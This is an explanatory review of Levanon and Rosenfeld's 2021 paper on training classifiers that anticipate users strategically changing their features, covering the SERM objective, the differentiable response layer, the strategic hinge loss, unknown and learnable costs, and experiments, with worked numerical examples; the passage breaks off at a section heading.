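# Levanon and Rosenfeld's "Strategic Classification Made Practical": training classifiers that anticipate gaming

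## The problem: classifying people who can change their features

Sagi Levanon and Nir Rosenfeld, both at the Technion – Israel Institute of Technology, published *Strategic Classification Made Practical* in July 2021 at ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences. The paper is about strategic classification, which means learning a classifier when the people it classifies can change their features, at a cost, to get a better decision. People have a reason to do this when they face automated decisions such as those about loans, hiring and admissions.

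Levanon and Rosenfeld mainly claim that their training method is practical and flexible. They call it practical because it runs on standard machine-learning tools and keeps its accuracy on real datasets once users respond, and flexible because the same framework can handle different costs, kinds of model and social aims. They argue that earlier work was mostly theory and gave practitioners little they could use.

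Levanon and Rosenfeld's running example is a bank that trains a classifier on past borrowers' records to predict who will repay. Applicants want the loan whether or not they will repay it, and those who know what the classifier rewards can adjust their applications to match. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) point out in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* that even creditworthy Americans routinely open a certain number of credit lines within a certain period to raise their credit scores. Once enough people do this, the number of credit lines predicts repayment less well than it did in the old records. Economists call this Goodhart's law: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

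### Features, costs and the best response

An applicant's features, x, are the recorded facts that the classifier takes as input (income, debts, number of credit cards). The bank wants to predict the label y, which is +1 if the applicant would repay and −1 if not. The classifier h uses a score function f to turn the features into one number, and the sign of that number is the decision, +1 for approval and −1 for refusal. In the simplest case f is linear, a weighted sum of the features plus a constant: f(x) = w·x + b.

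A cost function c(x, x') gives what a user pays, in money or effort, to change features from x to x'. The user's best response is then

Δ(x) = argmax over x' of [ h(x') − c(x, x') ]

In words, the user picks the features x' that give the largest gain from the decision minus the cost of getting there. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, set out the version of this model that most later work adopts, and they spelled out what the formula amounts to. An applicant whom the bank would approve anyway stays put. An applicant facing refusal looks for the cheapest x' that would win approval, and moves there only if it costs less than 2, because approval lifts the payoff from −1 to +1. (The 2 is just a choice of units. Milli and colleagues code the decisions as 0 and 1, so their users spend at most 1.)

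Levanon and Rosenfeld assume that changing a person's features x does not change their label y, so every change counts as gaming. For example, someone who opens three extra credit cards is no more likely to repay than before. This assumption excludes changes that bring real improvement, such as paying off old debt, which raises the score and also makes the person a better borrower. Podimata gives this counterexample in a 2025 survey of the field, *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality*.

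### Why the data depend on the classifier

The system first learns a classifier from data that nobody has yet had a reason to manipulate, then publishes it. Users see the classifier and respond with Δ, and the system classifies them on their new features. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits first and followers react. The system's payoff is the probability that h(Δ(x)) equals y, so it has to judge people's original merit from features they have since altered. The users' payoff is the average of h(Δ(x)) − c(x, Δ(x)). These aims conflict only partly, because the bank and a reliable borrower both want that borrower approved.

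Machine-learning systems are often used on data that differ from their training data. In strategic classification, the classifier itself causes the difference, because people change their features in response to it. The usual causes, such as a recession, would change the data in the same way whichever classifier a bank had chosen. In the standard case, according to *Strategic ML* (Rosenfeld, 2024), a tutorial at a later ICML, only people in a band just short of the decision boundary move, and they all land on the boundary. A different boundary would therefore cause a different band of people to move.

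An example with one feature makes this concrete. Suppose that people with x above 0 deserve approval, people below 0 do not, and the cost of a move is (x' − x)². Since approval is worth 2, nobody moves further than √2, about 1.41. A bank that ignores gaming puts its threshold at 0, which classifies the old records perfectly. It then approves every undeserving applicant above −1.41. Now let the bank raise the threshold to 1.41:

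| True x | Deserves approval? | Threshold at 0 | Threshold at 1.41 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −2 | no | would cost 4; stays, refused | would cost 11.66; stays, refused |
| −1 | no | pays 1, approved | would cost 5.83; stays, refused |
| −0.1 | no | pays 0.01, approved | would cost 2.29; stays, refused |
| 0.5 | yes | pays nothing, approved | pays 0.84, approved |
| 2 | yes | pays nothing, approved | pays nothing, approved |

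Accuracy is back to 100%, but the applicant at 0.5 now incurs a cost of 0.84 to get a loan that previously required no change. Everyone else between 0 and 1.41 also incurs a cost, which varies with their position. Milli and colleagues call the average of such costs the social burden. They proved that, for a broad class of cost functions, any classifier that is more accurate than the ordinary best one after users respond also imposes higher costs on deserving users.

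If the bank skipped the theory and simply retrained on the applications it received, it would get about halfway to the better threshold of 1.41 in this example. Assume that applicants are spread evenly along the line, and that the bank raises its threshold slightly whenever doing so would have reduced errors in the latest batch. At any threshold t, the applicants who have moved to exactly t include undeserving ones, whose true x lies between t − 1.41 and 0, and deserving ones, whose true x lies between 0 and t. Raising the threshold looks worthwhile only while the undeserving outnumber the deserving, so the bank stops at about 0.71, where it still approves undeserving applicants down to −0.71. It never reaches 1.41 because it doesn't account for applicants moving in response to its threshold. Geary, Gao and Gouk (2026) make the general point in *Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical*.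 Alternating between users' responses and refitting can approach a Nash equilibrium, in which each side's choice is best given the other's, whereas the leader's best commitment is a Stackelberg equilibrium, and it is unclear how close the two are in practice.

### Training on the responses

Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization, looks for the score function with the fewest errors on the training examples as recorded:

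minimize over f: Σ L(x_i, y_i, f)

Here L is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, and the sum runs over the examples. Levanon and Rosenfeld replace each recorded x_i with the features that person would present if f were the published rule:

minimize over f: Σ L(Δ_f(x_i), y_i, f) + λR(f)

Levanon and Rosenfeld call this strategic empirical risk minimization, or SERM. (The last term is an optional penalty R, with weight λ, that favors models with other desirable properties.) The score function now determines both where people move and how the system classifies them afterwards. In the one-feature example, the errors are proportional to the threshold's distance from 0 under ordinary training and from 1.41 under SERM, so minimizing them under SERM gives the correct threshold.

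The example is easier than the general problem because, with one feature, the bank only has to shift its threshold by a known amount. A similar fix works for a linear classifier over many features if the cost of changing them is the squared distance moved. Moving the boundary √2 further out then approves exactly the people whom the original boundary would have approved without gaming. Anyone assessing a more complicated method in this setting should keep this simple fix in mind. For non-linear classifiers, there is usually no formula for how users respond. Geary and colleagues describe SERM as a two-level optimization, with a search for each user's best move nested inside the search for the classifier. The best move typically changes abruptly, since a small change to the boundary can switch a user from moving to staying put. Gradient-based training needs a smoother response, so Levanon and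 Rosenfeld use a differentiable approximation.

The objective was not entirely new, and Levanon and Rosenfeld credit two theoretical papers with similar notions. Zhang and Conitzer (2021), in *Incentive-Aware PAC Learning*, proposed an "incentive-aware" version of empirical risk minimization and used a small example to show why the ordinary version fails. Half the population has feature value A and should be refused, while the other half has value B and should be approved. People at A can pass themselves off as B, and people at B can pass themselves off as C, a value nobody truly has. Ordinary training approves B and refuses A, which makes no errors on the training data. After release, everyone at A reports B, and the classifier is right only half the time. Approving only C makes no errors, because people at B can report C and people at A cannot.

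Sundaram, Vullikanti and colleagues (2020), in *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification*, also defined the error rate on altered features, and asked how many examples a learner needs to get it near its minimum. For linear classifiers, gaming adds essentially nothing to the standard bound on the data required if a given change costs the same for everyone. But if the cost of the same change can vary from person to person, no amount of data is enough in the worst case, even with two features. These results describe what a learner could achieve with enough data, but leave open how to train a model on a real dataset with the tools practitioners already use.

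### What Hardt and colleagues had provided

Hardt and colleagues did give an algorithm. Their opening example is school admissions. The number of books in a household predicts a child's success at school, so an admissions office might use it, and parents might then fill the attic with unread books. Going from 50 books to 100 costs the price of 50 books. Costs like this are what they call separable:

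c(x, x') = max{ 0, c₂(x') − c₁(x) }

Each state has a level, c₂, and the cost of moving up is the difference between the two states' levels. This makes the problem far easier, because users who want approval will go to the acceptable state with the lowest c₂, so only that lowest level affects who gets in. The system can therefore replace any classifier with a single cut-off on c₂ and approve the same people. With m training examples, the algorithm needs to try at most m + 1 cut-offs, and it picks the one with the fewest errors after users respond. Hardt and colleagues proved that, given enough examples, its accuracy comes arbitrarily close to the best possible, even when no efficient algorithm could otherwise learn the true pattern.

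The guarantees for Hardt and colleagues' main algorithm require a separable cost, under which, if moving from one state to another has a positive cost, moving back must be free. Squared distance is not separable because it is the same in both directions, and Sundaram and colleagues note that the guarantees do not carry over to costs based on distance. Levanon and Rosenfeld write that the algorithm "only supports separable costs". This is true of the main algorithm, but Hardt and colleagues also extended it to costs that are the minimum of several separable ones, although the running time grows exponentially with their number. They also proved that for general costs, even well-behaved distances, getting very close to the optimum is NP-hard, which means that almost certainly no efficient algorithm can do it in every case.

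### The case against theory alone

Levanon and Rosenfeld observe that algorithms for strategic classification were not in wide use by 2021, and they blame the field's theoretical bent. They name three obstacles:

- Researchers make strong assumptions to keep the mathematics tractable, above all that the cost function is fixed and known, and nobody understands well what happens when the assumptions fail.
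- Each method suits one narrow setting and does not extend easily beyond it.
- The available algorithms lag behind modern machine learning in scale, speed and the range of models they can express. A practitioner can't simply add a layer or swap the loss function, as one would with a neural network.

The paper's description of the literature is broadly right, with exceptions. Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, had already modelled a spam filter and the senders who react to it, with squared-distance costs. They reduced the game to a problem that standard solvers could handle and tested it on email. However, they assumed that senders have a smooth loss, whereas the users in Hardt and colleagues' model care about a yes-or-no decision. Hardt and colleagues also ran an experiment, on review spam from a Brazilian social network.

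It is harder to judge whether theory is what kept these methods out of use, because Levanon and Rosenfeld offer no evidence from banks or other would-be users. The first obstacle also applies to basic SERM, which needs the cost function to predict people's responses. In the earlier example, the threshold of 1.41 is right only if the bank knows the cost of moving. If moving is four times as expensive as the bank believes, people can move only 0.71, and the bank refuses every deserving applicant who starts below 0.71. If moving is half as expensive, undeserving applicants down to −0.59 get through. Rosenfeld's tutorial, three years later, still lists thirteen assumptions behind the standard setup, including costs that are "fixed, uniform, and known to all", and describes the field's experiments as semi-synthetic.

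The other two obstacles, narrow settings and outdated tooling, are the ones a general training method can address directly. Doing so meant giving up theoretical guarantees. Hardt and colleagues proved that their classifier came close to the best possible, while Levanon and Rosenfeld, as Podimata notes, provide only experiments.

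## How the method differentiates through users' responses

Gradient training adjusts parameters in small steps that lower the loss, so abrupt jumps in users' best responses make the SERM objective hard to minimize. In the earlier one-feature example, where a move costs the squared distance, suppose an applicant is at −0.5 and the bank slowly raises its threshold t. While t is below −0.5, the applicant qualifies without moving. For t between −0.5 and 0.91, the applicant moves to t. Once t passes 0.91, the move costs more than 2, so the reported feature drops from 0.91 back to −0.5, and the best response has no derivative at that jump.

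Following the slope of the applicant's payoff doesn't help find the response, because the decision is −1 everywhere below the threshold and +1 everywhere above it, so its slope is zero on both sides. A solver that starts at −0.5 and climbs the payoff would stay there, because the slope reflects the cost of moving but not the approval beyond the threshold.

The loss has a similar problem, because it counts errors. Levanon and Rosenfeld deal with that in the usual way, by training on a surrogate loss, a smooth stand-in for the count such as binary cross-entropy. That leaves the response. Geary and colleagues split the gradient of the loss L for one user into two parts, with θ standing for the classifier's parameters (here w and b):

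dL/dθ = ∂L/∂θ + (∂L/∂Δ) · (∂Δ/∂θ)

The first part of the gradient is the effect of changing the classifier while users' responses stay fixed. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients in neural networks, gives this directly. The second part is the effect of users changing their responses because the classifier changed. Computing it requires the derivative of the best response, which Levanon and Rosenfeld get from a differentiable approximation of that response called the strategic response layer.

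### Smoothing the decision

Inside the user's problem, Levanon and Rosenfeld replace the hard decision, sign(f(x')), with a smooth S-shaped function of the score z = f(x'):

σ*(z) = ½√((z/τ + 1)² + 1) − ½√((z/τ − 1)² + 1)

The smooth approximation of the hard decision rises from −1 to +1 and equals 0 at the decision boundary. The temperature τ controls how sharply it rises. A user with a score of 1 gets 0.62 at τ = 1 and 0.98 at τ = 0.2. As τ approaches zero, the function approaches the hard decision.

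Many other functions have this shape, but Levanon and Rosenfeld chose this one because its first term is convex (it curves upward, like a bowl) and its second is concave (it curves downward, like a dome). Standard solvers can reliably find the maximum of a concave function. If the cost c is convex, then −c is concave, so only the first term of σ* keeps the user's problem from being concave.

The convex-concave procedure, which Yuille and Rangarajan published in 2003, gets around that term by replacing it with a straight line. For each user, the algorithm runs as follows:

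1. Start the guess at the user's true features.
2. Replace the convex term with its tangent at the current guess.
3. Solve the resulting concave problem with a standard solver, and take the solution as the new guess.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guess barely moves, or for at most 100 rounds.
5. Compute the tangent once more at the final guess and keep it for the gradient calculation.

A convex function never falls below its tangent, so the simplified problem never overstates the user's payoff, and it matches that payoff at the current guess. Each round therefore leaves the user at least as well off as before. The procedure converges to a local maximum, which may not be the best move overall.

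Suppose, as an invented example, that f(x) = x, so the boundary is at 0, and that an applicant starts at −0.5 with squared cost. The exact best response is to move to 0, which costs 0.25. At τ = 1, the first three rounds give −0.20, −0.154 and −0.150, and the guess settles near −0.15. This simulated applicant stops short of the boundary and is refused the loan. At τ = 0.2, the guesses are −0.36, −0.18, 0.11 and 0.25, and they settle near 0.26. The applicant now overshoots the boundary, at a cost of 0.58 instead of 0.25.

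### The backward pass

Training requires knowing how the user's final position would shift if w or b changed slightly. Levanon and Rosenfeld compute this by passing the last concave problem to the differentiable solver from *Differentiable Convex Optimization Layers* (Agrawal, Amos and colleagues, 2019), rather than tracing it back through all the rounds.

The solver relies on the fact that the slope is zero at the top of a dome. If b changes slightly, the top moves to wherever the slope is zero again, and this condition determines how far it moves. With one feature, and G standing for the slope of the user's payoff at x',

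dx'/db = −(∂G/∂b) / (∂G/∂x')

With many features, the division becomes a system of linear equations. The software converts the problem into a standard form, and the method works with any solver for that form because the answer doesn't depend on how the solver found the maximum. Where no derivative exists, the software uses a least-squares solution as a heuristic. Agrawal and colleagues packaged this method as a layer for PyTorch and TensorFlow, two widely used neural-network libraries. Earlier tools made users rewrite their problems by hand.

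The users' response becomes one more layer between the data and the classifier, and the rest of the training code can stay as it is. This is the strongest support for calling the 2021 method practical to implement. The gradient is an approximation, though, because it is computed through only the last simplified problem rather than the whole procedure.

If the bank in the invented example raises its threshold by 0.01, the applicant's final score falls by about 0.010 at τ = 1 and by about 0.002 at τ = 0.2. Under the exact response it doesn't fall, because the applicant follows the boundary. A high temperature gives a much clearer training signal, but the simulated users behave less like exact best responders.

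### What the temperature does to simulated users

Levanon and Rosenfeld train at τ = 1 and evaluate at τ = 0.2, so the users in their tests are also smoothed, but less than in training. They report that their results are robust to changes in these settings. The table extends the invented example to other starting points.

| Starting x | Exact response | Response at τ = 1 | Response at τ = 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
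| −1.3 | moves to 0 | −1.10 | −1.29 |
| −0.5 | moves to 0 | −0.15 | 0.26 |
| −0.1 | moves to 0 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | stays at 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.60 |

Even the applicant at 0.5, whom the bank would approve anyway, incurs a cost to move further up. The error is largest for the applicant at −1.3. An exact best responder there would move, since the gain of 2 exceeds the cost of 1.69, but the smoothed applicant hardly moves at τ = 0.2 because σ* is almost flat that far from the boundary.

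In this example, exact best responders cross the boundary from as far away as −1.41, while smoothed users cross only if they start above −0.35 at τ = 1 or above −0.66 at τ = 0.2. No temperature would close the gap, because users who start below −1 never cross. Reaching the boundary raises σ* from about −1 to 0, a gain of at most 1, and the procedure only moves users toward higher payoffs, so it can't take them through a dip to reach a higher payoff on the other side. If the real datasets behave similarly, fewer users crossed the boundary in the paper's tests than the theory would predict.

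The same temperature τ can also have different effects in different models. Multiplying w and b by 5 leaves every decision unchanged, but σ* depends on f(x')/τ, so simulated users respond as if τ had dropped from 1 to 0.2. Training can therefore sharpen or soften the simulated responses by changing the size of the weights.

In *Computing Strategic Responses to Non-Linear Classifiers*, Geary, Gao and Gouk (2025) tested a cruder substitute for the hard decision than σ*, in which users try to raise the raw score f(x'). On a simple two-feature dataset with a linear classifier, some users moved too far past the boundary, and others stayed put even though crossing would have been worth the cost. Because the raw score has no upper limit, a user's cost of moving can exceed the value of approval, and Geary and colleagues had to check for this and return such users to their starting points. With σ*,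 no user's cost exceeds 2, because the function can't rise by more than that.

### Smoothed users and noisy users

Smoothed responses might seem more realistic than exact ones, since real people don't calculate perfectly. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021) argue against exact responses on those grounds in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*. If everyone best-responded, scores would pile up at the cut-off and leave a gap just below it. They cite the distribution of credit scores from 2003, which shows no such break even though lenders commonly used a cut-off of 620 for prime-rate loans. Scores on New York's high-school exit exams did have breaks at the pass marks, but teachers had caused them by nudging scores upward during grading, and the breaks vanished after the state reformed its grading.

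Jagadeesan and colleagues propose that each person best-responds to a slightly wrong version of the classifier, with parameters θ + ξ, where ξ is random noise with mean zero. One applicant at −0.5 might then aim for 0.1 and another for −0.1. Each still makes a sharp choice, and only the population's overall response is smooth. Levanon and Rosenfeld's layer has no randomness, so every applicant at −0.5 moves to the same point.

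The noise level in users' responses describes how people behave, and a bank could estimate it from data on individuals. It also affects which classifier is best. Jagadeesan and colleagues show that noisy responses lead to less extreme acceptance thresholds and a lower social burden than exact ones. Levanon and Rosenfeld, however, introduce τ to make the problem differentiable and don't fit it to anyone's behavior. So although noise and σ* both replace an abrupt response with a gradual one, the fact that noisy responses are realistic doesn't count in favor of σ*.

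### Which models and costs qualify

The procedure requires a convex cost and a score f that is linear in the features users can change. If f is nonlinear in those features, the first term of σ* may not be convex and the second may not be concave, in which case the split into convex and concave parts fails.

This still leaves room for neural networks in two ways. If users can change only some features, the score can treat the others in any way at all:

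f(x) = w·x_changeable + v·φ(x_fixed) + b

Here φ can be a neural network of any complexity, such as Levanon and Rosenfeld's recurrent network for company finances, in which only the latest year can change. Alternatively, users can move within the network's internal representation of their features, with the cost defined there too. As Levanon and Rosenfeld acknowledge, this only makes sense if the internal dimensions correspond to real properties that people can change. An applicant knows what it costs to pay off a credit card, but the cost of moving one unit in a hidden layer is not obvious.

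Neither option covers the ordinary case of a deep network whose inputs users can change directly. Geary and colleagues (2026) make this criticism, noting that the approach relies on convexity, which non-linear models generally lack.

### Speed

Each training step has to solve a small optimization problem several times for every user in the batch. Levanon and Rosenfeld report that the procedure mostly converged within 5 rounds, and most training runs within 7 passes over the data. (They give the tolerance for stopping as 0.01 in the main text and 0.001 in the appendix. In the invented example at τ = 1, that is the difference between three rounds and four.)

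Levanon and Rosenfeld timed the method on a single laptop with 16 GB of memory, using synthetic data with 750 training examples and five features. Solving all the users' problems in a batch in one call saved the most time. Larger batches greatly reduced both the total training time and the share of it spent simulating responses. They also timed the method on their real datasets.

These tests show that the method runs on ordinary hardware at small scale, but they provide little evidence about large datasets. Training time may already have been a constraint. For the credit data, Levanon and Rosenfeld trained on 3,000 of the 30,000 available examples "for training time purposes", although they noticed no change in performance with more.

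### A shortcut for linear classifiers

A year later, the same authors did without the solver in the most common setting. For a linear classifier and a cost equal to the Euclidean (straight-line) distance, the best response has a formula. Leaving out the constant b, it is

Δ(x) = x − (w·x / ‖w‖²) w  if −2 ≤ w·x/‖w‖ ≤ 0, and Δ(x) = x otherwise

The quantity w·x/‖w‖ is the user's distance from the boundary, negative on the refused side. Anyone within 2 units moves straight to the boundary, and everyone else stays put. The abrupt change between moving and staying is the only obstacle to gradient training. Levanon and Rosenfeld (2022), in *Generalized Strategic Classification and the Case of Aligned Incentives*, replace it with a sigmoid, which varies smoothly between 0 and 1, and multiply the movement by it.

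This takes much less computation, but it distorts responses too. Their switch never exceeds 0.73 for users on the refused side, so those users move at most 73% of the way to the boundary. The applicant at −0.5 ends up at −0.16, almost exactly where the response layer puts that applicant at τ = 1.

Rosenfeld's tutorial recommends the shortcut for linear classifiers with Euclidean, squared or similar quadratic costs. It recommends the solver for other convex costs and for scores that are linear in a representation of the features but not in the features themselves. Since much of the field works with linear classifiers and distance costs, many users of the 2021 framework wouldn't need the solver, which is its main technical component.

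### The strategic hinge loss

The 2022 paper also found a problem with feeding moved features into a standard loss. The hinge loss, max{0, 1 − y·f(x)}, is zero only if the classifier gets an example right and its score f(x) is at least 1 away from zero. Together with a penalty on large weights, it favors classifiers with a wide margin, meaning a wide gap between the boundary and the nearest examples. Such classifiers tend to do better on new data.

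Users who best-respond by moving land exactly on the boundary, so once anyone moves, the margin is zero for any classifier and can't distinguish good classifiers from bad ones. The loss also becomes flat. Let f(x) = x again, now with Euclidean cost, and take two undeserving applicants at −0.5 and −1.9. Both move to 0 and incur a loss of 1, although a small shift in the boundary would keep out the second applicant, while keeping out the first would require a large shift.

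Levanon and Rosenfeld propose measuring the margin from users' original features instead. With Euclidean cost, the system approves everyone whose original position is no more than 2 units short of the boundary. Their strategic hinge loss for the standard problem is therefore

max{0, 1 − y(w·x + 2‖w‖)}

The y must multiply both terms. Rosenfeld's slides omit it from the second, which would lower the loss for wrongly approved applicants. The two undeserving applicants now incur losses of 2.5 and 1.1, so the loss has a slope that training can use. In effect, the loss allows for the distance that users can move, which is the simple fix for linear classifiers, and it doesn't need to simulate any responses. *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* (2023) later adapted the loss to a wider set of costs.

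Levanon and Rosenfeld proved a bound on the error rate on new data that differs from the ordinary hinge-loss bound in only one term, where r, the length of the longest feature vector, becomes r + 2. They also compared the two losses on synthetic data with two features, averaging over 30 runs. On easy data, both reached roughly the best possible accuracy with the full training set, but the strategic hinge needed fewer examples to get there. On harder data, training on moved features never reached the best accuracy, and the training scores showed that overfitting wasn't the cause. Some of that gap could come from the softened formula, which stops users short of the boundary, rather than from the hinge loss itself.

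The criticism applies only partly to the 2021 method. The margin argument and the error bound assume the hinge loss and exact responses, whereas the 2021 paper gives cross-entropy as its example surrogate and smooths the responses. Cross-entropy would have the same flat stretch if responses were exact, because every user who moved would have a score of 0 and a loss of about 0.69. Smoothing largely prevents this at τ = 1, where the applicants at −0.5 and −0.1 in the table end up 0.40 apart, as far apart as they began. At τ = 0.2 they end up 0.08 apart. The higher temperature largely avoids the flat loss by putting users in the wrong places. The 2022 experiment doesn't show how much either effect matters for the response layer, because it simulated responses with the softened formula.

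## Extensions and experiments: costs, models and users' interests

Levanon and Rosenfeld tested their method on four real datasets and three small synthetic ones. In each test, they trained the models on people's original features and measured accuracy after simulated users had changed their features in response. They mainly compared their method with a strategy-blind model, which has the same form but is trained as if nobody will respond. The target is the non-strategic benchmark, which is the blind model's accuracy when users don't change their features.

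| Dataset | Examples used | Features | Task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spam | 7,076 | 15 | tell spammers from genuine users of a social network |
| Credit | 3,000 of 30,000 | 11 | predict default on credit card payments |
| Fraud | 984 of about 284,000 | 29 | detect fraudulent card transactions |
| Financial distress | 422 firms | 83 per time step | predict bankruptcy |

Positive and negative examples are equally common in every dataset except the one on firms, so guessing would be right half the time on the others. Of the firms, 67.7% did not go bankrupt.

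The experiments use real records but assumed costs for changing them. Levanon and Rosenfeld scaled the features so that their variances add up to 1. With squared-distance cost, an exact best responder can move at least 1.4 standard deviations in any direction, so gaming is severe by design. The credit features include age and past payments, and the cost of changing these, as described, is calculated in the same way as for any other feature. The features in the fraud and bankruptcy data are anonymous, so nobody can judge whether the assumed costs are plausible.

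### Accuracy on real data

The spam test repeats an experiment by Hardt and colleagues, whose algorithm needs a separable cost. They used max{0, v·(x' − x)}, with hand-picked weights v. Under this cost, any change that doesn't raise v·x is free. Unless the classifier weights the features in exactly the same proportions as v, everyone can win approval for nothing. Hardt and colleagues therefore trained on the linear cost but tested on a mixture:

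c(x, x') = (1 − γ) · max{0, v·(x' − x)} + γ · ‖x' − x‖²

The benchmark is 81%, but the blind model falls to about 54% once users move. Hardt and colleagues' algorithm gets about 69% when γ is close to 0 and drops to 50% as γ grows. SERM reaches about 80% once γ is at least 0.2.

This comparison favors SERM, which trains on the same mixed cost that the test uses, while the older algorithm can use only the linear part. The result shows that supporting more kinds of cost helps, but not which algorithm would do better if both had the right cost function.

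Levanon and Rosenfeld also tested squared-distance cost on several datasets, then repeated the tests with the cost halved and doubled. SERM beat the blind model by a wide margin and came close to the benchmark every time.

Shifting the blind model's threshold should also match the benchmark. Elan Rosenfeld and Nir Rosenfeld point out in *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* that, for costs based on distance, a system that can predict responses exactly loses no accuracy to gaming. With a linear classifier and squared distance, the system only has to shift the threshold. The same fix works for the mixed spam cost, because it also depends only on the change x' − x, so every user can raise their score by the same maximum amount. Levanon and Rosenfeld don't compare SERM with a shifted blind model, so their results are good evidence that gradient training through the response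 layer finds a good classifier, but weak evidence that these problems needed it.

### A recurrent network for company finances

Levanon and Rosenfeld use the bankruptcy data to test a nonlinear model. Each firm has up to 14 time steps of financial features, and a recurrent neural network processes them in order, carrying a summary of the past from one step to the next. Firms can change only the features at the final step. Levanon and Rosenfeld argue that a firm's history is fixed by the time somebody assesses it. The restriction also keeps the score linear in the features firms can change, as the solver requires.

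SERM beat a blind recurrent network by roughly 15 percentage points, regardless of how much history the models used. With two or more time steps, it nearly matched the benchmark. A 20% test set holds only about 84 firms, so one firm changes the result by more than a percentage point, but a 15-point gap averaged over several random splits is unlikely to be noise.

The network is closer to the linear case than it looks, because the earlier steps only add a constant to each firm's score and the weights on the features firms can change are the same for all firms. Every firm can therefore raise its score by the same maximum amount, so shifting the blind network's threshold would work here too.

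### Costs that the system can influence

The extensions to the cost function are a better test of flexibility, because a fixed shift no longer solves the problem. In one of them the system has some control over costs. A bank that considers how many credit cards an applicant has may also issue cards, for example, and can change its fees or eligibility rules. Training then chooses the cost function c together with the classifier:

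minimize over c and f: Σ L(Δ_f^c(x_i), y_i, f) + r(c₀, c)

Here c₀ is the original cost and r is a penalty for changing it.

The synthetic test has two features, and only one of them distinguishes deserving from undeserving users. The cost is almost purely linear and initially weights both features equally. The classifier must weight them in the same proportion, or users could cross its boundary at almost no cost. Half its weight therefore goes to a useless feature, and its accuracy is 72% (the paper prints "0.72%", clearly a slip). When the system can adjust the cost weights, it moves them from (0.5, 0.5) to (2.3, 0.6). Gaming the informative feature then becomes much more costly, so the classifier can rely on it, and accuracy rises to 97%. The best possible cost would give 100%. The paper lists that cost as (2, 0) in one place and (1, 0) in another, but in both versions only the informative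 feature is costly to change.

Levanon and Rosenfeld report only accuracy for this test. The learned costs are higher than the original ones on both features, and a real bank would want to know how the increase affected deserving applicants.

### Costs that the system doesn't know

When the system has only a rough estimate of the cost, Levanon and Rosenfeld have it prepare for the worst case in a set C of plausible costs:

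minimize over f: max over c in C of Σ L(Δ_f^c(x_i), y_i, f)

In their test, the groups' centers are 1.2 apart and the cost of moving is a multiple of squared distance. The true multiple is 0.5, but the system's estimate is 2, so users can move twice as far as the estimate implies. Accuracy is 74% when the classifier is trained on the wrong estimate, about 100% when it is trained on the true cost, and 91% when it is trained with the worst-case objective over multiples from 0.3 to 3.7.

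The 91% accuracy is for the true cost and is not a guaranteed minimum across the whole set of costs. Users who best respond exactly could move 2.58 at the lowest cost in the range and 0.74 at the highest. That difference is larger than the gap between the groups, so no single threshold could separate the groups at both ends.

At ICML 2024, Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld analyzed the problem formally for a system that gets only one attempt, such as a financial regulator that can't try out several rules and watch how people react. They proved that even a tiny error in the cost estimate can severely reduce accuracy. For any two cost functions in their family that assign different costs to the features, there is a dataset on which each cost function allows a perfect classifier, but a classifier that is perfect under one is no better than random guessing under the other.

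An example with one feature shows the idea behind the proof. Suppose the system is designed for users who can move 1.41, but they can move only 1.40. All the deserving users are at 0.001 and all the undeserving ones are at −0.001. The system sets its threshold near 1.41, so every deserving user falls just short.

Such data are unusual, of course. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld therefore also worked out the damage when each group follows a bell curve, with the groups centered at μ and −μ and a spread of σ in every direction. If the system misjudges how far users can move by ε, its error rate rises by

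Φ(‖μ‖/σ) − ½ [ Φ((‖μ‖ − ε)/σ) + Φ((‖μ‖ + ε)/σ) ]

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Small mistakes do little harm if the groups are far apart relative to ε. The trouble is that a small mistake about the cost can mean a large ε when a feature is cheap to change. With a cost of 0.01 times the squared distance users can move about 14 units, and with 0.02 they can move 10. Deliberately assuming that moves are cheap isn't safe either, because the resulting threshold can be out of reach for deserving users.

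Their remedy is again to minimize the worst-case loss over a set of costs, but with guarantees. They use a version of the strategic hinge loss from 2022:

max{0, 1 − y(β·x + u‖β‖\*)}

Here β is the vector of weights, and u‖β‖\* is the most that any user can raise their score under a given cost. The cost function affects the loss only through this number. For a given classifier, the algorithm can therefore find the worst cost by sorting the training examples and checking the points where the slope of the loss changes. It then adjusts the classifier to reduce the loss under that cost, and repeats. The loss isn't convex, so training could get stuck, but adding a penalty proportional to u‖β‖\* makes it convex as long as the penalty's weight is at least the share of positive examples. After T rounds, the result is within roughly 1/√T of the best achievable worst-case loss on the training data.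 A second version works on small batches. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld also corrected an error in the bound that Levanon and Rosenfeld had published with the original strategic hinge loss.

This improves on the 2021 proposal, which came with no guarantees, but it covers only linear classifiers and is entirely theoretical. The guarantee doesn't apply if the true cost lies outside the chosen set. If the set is very wide, even the best worst-case result may be poor, as in the 2021 test.

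### Movement along a curve

Ordinary cost functions let users change any feature independently of the others, which is often unrealistic. For example, someone who takes on a bigger mortgage will also have higher monthly payments. Levanon and Rosenfeld model such links by assuming that real data lie on or near a curved surface, called a manifold, and that users can't leave it. The system learns the surface from the data with an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses examples and reconstructs them. It then finds the tangent at each user's position, which is the flat surface that best matches the curved one there. Simulated users can move only along this tangent, because flat constraints are easy to add to the solver.

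In the test, users lie on the curve x₂ = −x₁², with x₁ spread evenly from −5 to 5, and those with positive x₁ deserve approval. SERM with learned tangents gets 98% accuracy, the blind model gets 89%, and SERM without the constraint gets 52%.

The blind model's score is about what one would expect. Moving along the curve from x₁ = −1 to 0 costs 1² + 1² = 2, which equals the value of approval, so the undeserving users between −1 and 0, a tenth of the population, are approved.

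Levanon and Rosenfeld attribute the 52% accuracy to the false assumption that users can move freely along x₁, but that assumption can explain only a small part of the drop. It would push the threshold out to 1.41, which deserving users below about 0.84 can't reach. These users are only 8% of the population, so accuracy would still be about 92% if users responded exactly. The smoothed responses or a failure in training may account for the rest. The test shows that the tangent constraint works on a simple curve, but the 46-point improvement probably overstates the constraint's value.

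### Regularizing for users' interests

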